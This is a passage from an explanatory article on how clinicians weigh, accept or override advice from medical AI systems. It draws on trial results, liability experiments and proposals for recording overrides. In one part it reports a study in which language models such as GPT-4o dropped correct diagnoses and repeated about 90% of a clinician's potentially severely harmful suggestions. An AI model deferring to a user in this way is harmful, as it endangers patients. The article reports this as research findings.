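0.25 × 6ʷ.

With full weight (w = 1), the odds are 1.5, or a 60% chance of pneumonia. With half weight (w = 0.5), they are about 0.61, or 38%. If she treats only patients above 50%, she leaves this patient untreated when she gives the AI's prediction half weight, even though she moved towards it.

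If she and the AI had reacted to the same shadow on the image, giving the AI's assessment full weight would count one piece of evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also neglected this overlap. Telling doctors to trust the AI more would therefore correct their underweighting of its advice but make the double counting worse.

A 2024 study by Ethan Goh and colleagues drew the most attention to discarded advice. They gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4, then a leading language model, as well as their usual references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a later trial by the same group, GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about patient care, but the physicians using it took longer over the cases and again did not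 automatically do better than the model alone.

### Physicians working with newer systems

One proposed explanation for the 2024 result was that the physicians didn't know how to prompt a chatbot. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this by building the prompting into the system. Their version of GPT-4 analyzed each case, compared its analysis with the physician's, and listed where the two agreed and the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The 70 physicians worked on the same cases as in 2024. They scored an average of 85% if they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% if they saw it after giving their own, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

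In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites its sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 exam-style questions, first alone and then with CORA's answer.

| Study | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
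| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | about 88% |

The last figure covers only the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the citations. Physicians in the two newer studies ended with scores much closer to the AI's, and in the trial by Everett and colleagues the remaining gap was not significant. The comparison across studies is rough because the physicians differed, and by 2026 many of them used such tools every week.

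There were 92 decisions where only one of the physician and CORA was right at first and the physician did not take CORA's advice. CORA had been right in 61 of these, so those rejections were mistakes. The physicians would have scored higher by rejecting its advice less often, though they could not have known in advance which rejections were mistaken.

Physicians mostly accepted CORA's correct advice when they thought a citation supported it (93 of 121 cases) and mostly rejected it when they thought none did (33 of 50). But some citations only seemed to support the answer. When CORA was wrong and a citation looked supportive, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Checking the sources is sensible, but it can still lead a doctor to reject good advice or accept bad advice.

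Unlike an exam answer, a treatment plan has many parts, so a doctor can discard advice just by leaving it out. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 100 cases from questions that general physicians had sent to specialists, and had specialists rate thousands of possible actions. In April 2026, they ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases each, some with help from GPT-5.4. Access to AI improved the plans, but the physicians who had it still scored below many AI systems alone. The chat transcripts contained many appropriate suggestions that the physicians left out of their plans. Plans that included every suggestion would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and the answers GPT-5.4 had given them.

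The physicians did not necessarily consider each suggestion and reject it. They sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case and may have skimmed the replies. The scoring also favoured completeness. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the physician had only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some physicians may not have thought part of the task.

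*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, found that physicians were more selective. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 invented patients and could revise them after seeing an AI recommendation. The share of plans that followed the reference guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, and only 3% of plans were rated lower after revision. Physicians left their plans unchanged in 22.1% of ordinary clinic cases but only 7.5% of specialist cases, so they deferred more often outside their own field. The study had no comparison group that revised without AI, a language model graded the plans, and plans that list more items tend to score higher against guidelines. The researchers cite earlier work in which language models recommended more tests and referrals than the treating physicians,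 at higher cost, so leaving out some of those suggestions is probably good judgement.

The best evidence from real patients comes from Kenya. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has a tool called AI Consult that reads the notes as a clinician writes them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. In an earlier study of 39,849 visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians with the tool made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, with 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and do much of the work of doctors in Kenya.

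A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 716 of these 1,000 decisions were unjustified. In at least 289 of the 716, the clinical officers had followed part of the advice, since they rejected it outright in only 232 of the 1,000 cases and followed it fully in only 195.

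It is unclear whether these rejections harmed patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The panel also judged from written records, whereas a clinical officer may have known that a patient couldn't pay for the recommended test or had already had it elsewhere.

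These studies are fairly strong evidence that physicians now leave useful advice unused, at least on paper, but they don't justify deferring to every system. *AI Consilium* also describes a randomised study in which deliberately biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and showing the clinicians a visual explanation did not solve the problem.

### Three questions for an objection

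A clinician who wants to reject a recommendation can ask herself three questions, which follow from the cases above.

1. Can she name the route by which the data mislead, or the fact that the system lacks?
2. Does that route predict something that someone could check, and that would look different if she were wrong?
3. Does the check bear it out?

The doctors who objected to the asthma rule had a good answer to the first question. They could attribute the low death rate among asthmatic patients to the intensive treatment those patients received. A doctor who had said only that asthma is dangerous would have been right, but would not have explained why so few of these patients died.

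If intensive care produced the low death rate, the records should show asthmatic patients going to intensive care more often than other patients who were equally ill on arrival. Asthmatics who didn't get that care should have no advantage. In the invented pneumonia cohort, 50 asthmatic patients went home. About 12 of them would have died if their risk at home was 25%, but only about three if asthma protected people and their risk was 6%, so even 50 records could be enough to distinguish the two possibilities. Doctors tend to send home the mildest cases, so a high death rate in this group would be especially strong evidence for the explanation, while a low one would be only weak evidence against it.

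The project's inpatient records couldn't show how asthmatics fared at home. However, asthma still lowered the estimated risk in the 2015 model, which also accounted for 45 other findings. This is some evidence against the idea that asthmatics arrived less ill. So the objection holds up on the first two questions but only partly on the third. That was enough reason not to use the rule on patients, because a mistake could have been fatal and the alternative was ordinary care.

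Suppose a system recommends bisoprolol for a 70-year-old man with stable heart failure, and his doctor refuses because the drug weakens the heartbeat. She is right about that effect, but the drug had the same effect on patients in the CIBIS-II trial, and more of them survived on it than on placebo. Her objection therefore gives no reason to think the trial was misleading.

She could then suggest that her patient is sicker than the people in the trial. That properly answers the first question, and if she is right, the benefit should shrink or reverse in severe heart failure. The COPERNICUS trial tested a similar drug, carvedilol, in 2,289 patients with severe disease, and 130 patients died on carvedilol compared with 190 on placebo. Her objection therefore fails the third question, and rejecting the advice would be a mistake. If the man had arrived in shock or with his lungs full of fluid,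 she would have found a real broken leg, because the trials excluded such patients.

Sometimes an ordinary test can show whether the clinician's objection was right. In the study by Bergamaschi and colleagues, one physician rejected advice to start levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before a confirmatory test. The reason to wait is that the next result may be normal, and a repeat blood test will show whether it is.

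Asking the AI whether the objection is sound is a much weaker check. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave language models 61 published hospital cases, with and without a clinician's opinion. When the opinion left out the correct diagnosis, the models were less likely to include it, by 5.4 percentage points on average and 29.8 points for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also repeated about 90% of the clinician's suggestions that experts had rated as potentially causing severe harm. The best models barely changed their diagnoses, but a doctor may not know whether she is using one of them.

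The trial by Everett and colleagues found signs of the same effect with real physicians. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the physician's first diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A doctor who wants an independent opinion should ask before stating her own view, preferably in a new conversation. Lopez and colleagues also found that telling the model the clinician was unsure recovered much of the lost accuracy.

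The three questions are not a validated instrument, and they can be unfair to a doctor who has noticed something she can't yet put into words. An experienced clinician may sense that a patient is getting worse before any measurement changes. That is a good reason to go back to the bedside and look for the cause, but a weak reason to discard a treatment that has done well in trials. Articulate doctors have an advantage, because a clever person can invent a route for almost any objection. The second and third questions are meant to catch these invented routes.

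### When there is no time to check

At three in the morning a doctor often has to act before she can answer the third question. What she should do then depends on how likely the advice is to be wrong and on how bad each mistake would be. Let q be the probability that the advice is wrong, F the harm of following wrong advice, and R the harm of rejecting right advice. Rejecting does less expected harm if qF > (1 − q)R, which is the same as

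q > R / (F + R).

In the invented cohort, wrongly sending an asthmatic patient home adds 20 percentage points to the risk of death. Suppose an unnecessary hospital stay does as much harm as adding half a percentage point. Then the doctor should admit the patient if she thinks there is more than a 2.4% chance (0.5/20.5) that the advice is wrong, even if the argument about the data isn't settled.

The same reasoning often favours accepting the advice. If a system suggests a cheap blood test or an earlier follow-up visit, little is lost if the advice is wrong, but rejecting correct advice could mean missing a disease. Wu and colleagues estimated that doing nothing would have carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems' recommendations. More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions. A doctor who can't check the advice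 should therefore be readier to accept it when it adds a safe step than when it withholds care she would normally give. This shouldn't be extended to drugs, because adding a drug can be the dangerous choice, as it was in CAST.

Many decisions are also less urgent than they seem. In CIBIS-II, bisoprolol prevented about 5.5 deaths per 100 patients over 16 months. If the benefit builds up evenly, waiting a week to read the trial or call a cardiologist lowers a stable patient's chance of survival by about 0.08 percentage points. Never starting the drug lowers it by the full 5.5, so the doctor should set a deadline for deciding. When waiting is riskier, she can sometimes take a reversible step, such as giving a low first dose or observing the patient overnight, and check the recommendation in the meantime.

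A worried doctor can use the formula to justify almost any rejection by imagining a large enough F. The formula also applies to only one patient at a time. If doctors admit every doubtful case, the hospital runs out of beds, and R is no longer small for the patients still waiting in the emergency department.

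## Rules for settling a disagreement, and who is liable

If a doctor examines her objection carefully and still disagrees with the system, someone has to choose a treatment. Philosophers and guideline writers have proposed three rules: defer to the system, overrule it, or ask another doctor. Pozzi and colleagues apply all three to their case of a 75-year-old patient with a blood clot in the lung.

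### Three rules and one patient

In an imaginary case, a patient arrives with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat, and has a small clot in a small artery of the lung. As many as 30% of people with an untreated clot in the lung die, but clots like this one may not always need treatment. The patient's history of bleeding and kidney disease also makes blood thinners riskier. An AI system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as doctors, recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr Parker would give none and watch the patient closely.

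If Dr Parker defers to the system, the patient gets the full dose. Pozzi and colleagues attribute the rule of deferring to two pairs of researchers, though both pairs qualify it. Bjerring and Busch (2021) argued that a doctor who wants to believe what is most likely true should align her verdict with a superior system's, but they worried that this would undermine patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens (2020) discussed a dermatologist and a system that disagree with similar confidence. They thought deferring would seem reasonable, since the system has probably learned from several experts.

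Pozzi and colleagues object that claims about the accuracy of medical AI are often inflated, and that PE-TER has no access to what the patient has told Dr Parker about earlier trouble with these drugs. Dr Parker also has to explain the treatment to the patient, and "the system recommended it" is a poor explanation. These objections are weaker for a task such as finding diabetic eye disease in a photograph, where the image contains nearly everything that matters.

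If Dr Parker overrules the system, the patient gets monitoring. Under guidelines from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association, and under the EU's AI Act, a human should be able to overrule medical AI. These don't tell her to do so whenever she disagrees, and Pozzi and colleagues complain that such guidelines leave open when she should. A doctor can use this power because she has found an error or because she dislikes computers. To illustrate the danger of unjustified overrides, Pozzi and colleagues cite a 2015 rollercoaster accident at the Alton Towers theme park, in which five people were seriously hurt after staff overrode a computerised safety system. They know of no documented case like it in medicine, although the Nairobi clinicians' responses to red alerts suggest that unjustified overrides are common there.

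The third rule, from Kempt and Nagel (2022), is that another physician must give an opinion if an AI diagnosis contradicts the first physician's. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, unlike a doctor and a program. Pozzi and colleagues reply that a clot needs prompt treatment, and that the second physician may suggest yet another drug. The objection about delay is weak here because Dr Parker plans to give no treatment. If the second physician answers within an hour and prefers blood thinners, the patient gets them sooner than under Dr Parker's plan.

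Where a question has a right answer, a second opinion can help a lot. Suppose a doctor and a system each get 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree in 32% of cases. If a second doctor, also right 80% of the time and independent of both, settles those cases, the share of correct diagnoses is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.8 ≈ 90%.

This takes a second doctor's time for about a third of the hospital's patients. If the second doctor tends to make the same mistakes as the first, most of the gain disappears.

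Pozzi and colleagues also think it is unwarranted to require a check only when the doctor and the system disagree, since both can be wrong together. In this example, both are wrong in 4% of cases. But the first doctor is wrong in half of the disagreements and only about 6% of the agreements, so a hospital with few spare doctors should have them check the disagreements.

### Working out what the disagreement is about

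Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard protocol. They want the doctor to ask whether the disagreement comes from different evidence, a different weighing of the same evidence, or different values. She can then look for more evidence, repeat a test, change the dose or refer the patient. They suggest that Dr Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which would partly follow PE-TER's advice.

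A compromise isn't necessarily safer than either of the plans it comes from. Suppose the full dose leaves a 1% risk of serious harm from clots and a 6% risk of serious bleeding, while monitoring leaves risks of 3% and 2%. If the two harms are about equally bad, the total is 7% for the full dose and 5% for monitoring. A short course that falls halfway on both risks has a total of 6%, which is worse than monitoring. The short course is the safest option only if the first weeks of treatment give most of the protection while the bleeding risk keeps building up. With 1.2% for clots and 3% for bleeding, for example, its total would be 4.2%. Dr Parker would need medical evidence to know which case she is in, because she can't infer it from her disagreement with PE-TER.

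The proposal also leaves open who decides if the disagreement persists. Dr Parker still has to decide whether to prescribe, so in practice this is the overruling rule with a duty to take the advice seriously first. That duty is useful because different disagreements call for different responses. If PE-TER lacks a fact, such as the patient's earlier reaction to the drug, she should discount its advice. If she and PE-TER differ over how likely a bleed is, a colleague or a published trial may help. If they agree on the risks and differ only over which matters more, the patient is the right person to ask. The three-question test for an objection fits the first two kinds of disagreement but not the third, because no check can show that somebody fears a bleed too much.

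### When rejected advice proves right

In a malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and thereby caused an injury. Stanford HAI (2024) described the case law on medical AI as sparse, and in September 2026 researchers still wrote that there were too few real negligence cases to study. What is known about liability for an override therefore comes mostly from legal analysis and experiments with hypothetical lawsuits.

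The most influential analysis is by Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. They imagined a system that recommends a dose of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The dose may be standard or not, the advice right or wrong, and the doctor may follow it or not, which makes eight scenarios. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they concluded that under current law a doctor is liable only if she departs from standard care and the patient is injured. The table below shows the result for each scenario.

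| Advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, right | No injury | Injury, liable |
| Standard dose, wrong | Injury, not liable | No injury |
| Nonstandard dose, right | No injury | Injury, not liable |
| Nonstandard dose, wrong | Injury, liable | No injury |

A doctor who rejects correct but unusual AI advice harms her patient but is legally safe. Price and colleagues therefore thought the "safest" use of AI was to confirm what the doctor already planned to do, which wastes much of its value. The law also protects a doctor who refuses to send home an asthmatic patient with pneumonia. It would have protected the cardiologists who withheld beta-blockers from patients with heart failure while textbooks still warned against the drugs.

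The standard of care can change. HealthExec quotes Price and colleagues as expecting courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence "well before physicians are held liable for rejecting AI". *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, says that most legal experts still hold the human professional responsible for the final decision. It adds that a doctor might one day be negligent for ignoring a tool that has become standard.

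### How mock jurors judge the doctor

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the chemotherapy scenarios on a representative sample of American adults. The standard dose was 900 mg every three weeks and the nonstandard dose was 4,500 mg. The treatment harmed the patient in every scenario, so a doctor who rejected the AI's advice had rejected correct advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning a lower risk of liability.

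In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with American and German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German judges routinely appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case.

| Advice and response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
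|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the figure of about 6.1 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

In every group, the doctor who rejected standard advice received the worst rating, having gone against both ordinary practice and the system. In the 2020 American ratings, following the system added 1.22 points (5.09 − 3.87) and giving the standard dose added 0.68 (4.55 − 3.87), which together account for the whole gap between the best and worst ratings. So jurors cared about standard care, as Price and colleagues expected, but they cared more about whether the doctor had followed the system.

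By 2023 the same two effects had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29. The pattern held up, as Tacconelli and colleagues say, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. The question's wording had changed slightly, so it's hard to say whether Americans had become less impressed by medical AI. When the advice was nonstandard, none of the three newer groups gave significantly different ratings to accepting it and rejecting it.

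Participants in these experiments gave ratings rather than verdicts, and none of them heard expert witnesses argue or discussed the case with other jurors. The physicians all came from four university hospitals and may judge a colleague less harshly than a court's expert would.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

In a 2025 study, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and to decide whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the study, and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

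| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of scans it passes as normal are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, the share of participants who held the radiologist liable was about 17 percentage points higher when the radiologist disagreed with a correct AI than when no AI was used. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong did not significantly protect the radiologist unless participants learned how rarely the AI misses anything.

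Telling participants that half of the alarms were false removed the penalty for the brain bleed but reduced it much less for the cancer. The leniency is doubtful as medical reasoning, because if half of a system's alarms are real, an alarm about a possibly fatal bleed is an excellent reason to look again. But the radiologist had looked at the scan herself and may have had good reason to think this alarm was false.

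Judgements of liability also depend on whether the radiologist first reads the scan without the AI. The same team later tested this with 282 participants in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). The radiologist again missed a bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result visible, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. When she had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer, so radiology practices face a trade-off between time and liability.

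### Which way the incentives push

According to both the legal analysis and the experiments, accepting standard advice is the safe course. The legal analysis favours rejecting unusual advice, but the mock jurors were roughly neutral or slightly preferred accepting it. A radiologist whose AI flags something has a reason to order another scan even when she is fairly sure nothing is there. The extra scans protect some patients but are unnecessary for others.

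The pressure is weaker than the jurors' percentages suggest, because a doctor rarely gets sued over a patient who does well. Tobia and colleagues point out that liability depends on two probabilities, that harm occurs and that a court blames the doctor for it. Take the 50.0% and 72.9% from the brain bleed case as rough chances of losing after agreeing and disagreeing with the AI. A doctor who rejects advice then lowers her total risk of losing a lawsuit if doing so cuts the chance of harm by more than

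1 − 50.0/72.9 ≈ 31%.

The reduction would be far larger than that if the AI recommended sending an asthmatic patient home, but it might not be if the AI recommended a small change of dose. In the second case, a doctor who worries about lawsuits may follow advice she doubts.

Doctors' accounts suggest that the fear of disagreeing with AI can fade. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports that radiologists in Britain's National Health Service who used software to prioritise chest X-rays were at first slightly wary of disagreeing with it, but soon became comfortable overriding it. In focus groups reported by Medical Economics (2025), 18 American and European surgeons generally accepted that final responsibility stays with them. Contracts between hospitals and software companies can still shift some of the cost of a lawsuit before it reaches a court.

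### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation. This mostly governs how companies design the system and how hospitals use it. It doesn't specify when a doctor should override the output, and it doesn't protect her from a lawsuit or from her employer if she does. The duties for high-risk systems also don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which probably includes most medical software.

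In the United States, a 2016 statute exempts decision-support software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration relaxed its guidance on this exemption for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option makes clinical sense. The statute and the guidance concern what companies may sell without review, and don't settle whether a doctor was negligent.

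Some newer laws keep a human in charge of insurance denials. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny insured care as medically unnecessary, so an insurer can't leave that decision to an algorithm. The law doesn't help a hospital doctor whose employer objects to how often she rejects its software's recommendations.

### What an override record should contain

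Hospitals can learn from overrides only if they record more than a click on "reject". Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose storing the patient's state, the recommendation, whether the clinician accepted, modified or rejected it, what she did instead, who she is, how the organisation gets paid, and what happened to the patient. Two more entries seem worth adding: the clinician's view before she saw the advice, if she had formed one, and her reason for the decision, in a form that someone else can check.

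For the woman with the transplanted kidney, the record would show that her estimated risk was 2%, that the AI recommended sending her home, and that the doctor admitted her and started intravenous antibiotics. The doctor's reason might be "past transplant patients survived because we admitted them". If several doctors write something similar, an engineer knows which term of the model to inspect and which patients to compare.

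The outcome is the easiest entry to misread. Suppose the system advises sending 100 such transplant patients home, doctors admit them all, and two die. If about eight would have died at home, the overrides saved roughly six lives, but no single record shows which patients were saved. An analyst who looks only at outcomes would count 98 needless overrides. A model retrained on these outcomes without data on the treatments would again learn that transplant patients are at low risk.

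The reason matters because different overrides call for different repairs. Singh and colleagues list five kinds:

- The clinician knows something that the system doesn't, such as that the patient has stopped taking his tablets. The system needs that information as an input.
- She has the same information and disagrees. The recommendation itself may be wrong.
- She agrees but has no time or staff to act today. The model needs no correction.
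- A hospital protocol forbids the action. The system should take the protocol into account.
- She lacks the skill or confidence to carry the advice out. She may need training or support.

Clinicians won't fill in long forms. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would get 400 to 600 recommendations a week. At ten seconds each, 500 records would take about 83 minutes, so they recommend limiting each record to one or two clicks. A hospital could ask for a written reason only when the stakes are high, or for a random sample of cases.

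### Training a model on overrides

Singh and colleagues want to go further and train the system on cases where doctors override it. Developers already train chatbots on people's choices between two answers, and a doctor who replaces a recommendation has made a similar choice. They also argue that whoever starts collecting such data early gains a growing advantage. All of them work at Altitude, a company that has tried to learn from clinicians' feedback in a live deployment. They report no results and say that validation is under way.

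They see a danger in simply counting votes. In their example, 35 of 50 clinicians refuse to start a useful heart failure drug themselves and refer the patient to a cardiologist, mostly because they have never prescribed it. A system that learned from the majority would stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias, and propose giving each clinician a weight of

β₀ + β₁κ,

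where κ is her estimated capability in that field, from 0 to 1, and the two β values are settings that the developer chooses.

Whether a weighted vote favors the drug depends on the settings. Suppose each vote has a weight of β₀ + β₁ × capability, and the 35 who refuse the drug have a capability of 0.2 while the 15 who accept it have 0.9. With β₀ = 0.2 and β₁ = 1, the drug wins by 16.5 to 14, but raising β₀ to 0.5 makes it lose by 24.5 to 21.

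The larger difficulty is that Singh and colleagues would have the system rate a clinician as more capable when the current model predicts her choices well. If only one doctor noticed the asthma error, her choices would keep differing from the model's predictions, so the system would rate her as less capable and give her objections less weight. As a safeguard, Singh and colleagues would discard any model whose preferred actions were associated with worse outcomes in patients it had not learned from. But if the only asthmatic patients doctors send home, as the model recommends, are the mildest cases, those patients will do well and the faulty model will pass. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes can mislead in this way and that developers would need methods to separate the effect of a treatment from the effect of which patients were chosen for it.

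Some overrides are also clinicians' mistakes. A model trained to agree with the Nairobi clinicians' unjustified responses to red alerts would have learned to withhold mostly good advice. If doctors test Black patients for stroke less often, they may also reject more recommendations to test them. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the method would give heavy weight to a skilled doctor's biased override, and say it needs a fairness constraint, which it doesn't yet have, before anyone deploys it at scale. They also warn that once a system stops making a recommendation, clinicians can't accept or reject it, so they don't generate the data that would show it was right.

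A hospital can avoid much of this by using overrides to decide what to investigate and having people decide what to change in the model. Forty rejected recommendations to send asthmatic patients home are a good reason to examine the asthma term, even if some of the doctors were wrong. Clinicians and engineers can then check the explanation against treatment records or a trial before anyone edits the model. This is slower than automatic retraining, and a hospital with thousands of overrides a week could review only a sample. The sample should also include some accepted recommendations, since a doctor who accepts nearly everything leaves few overrides to investigate.
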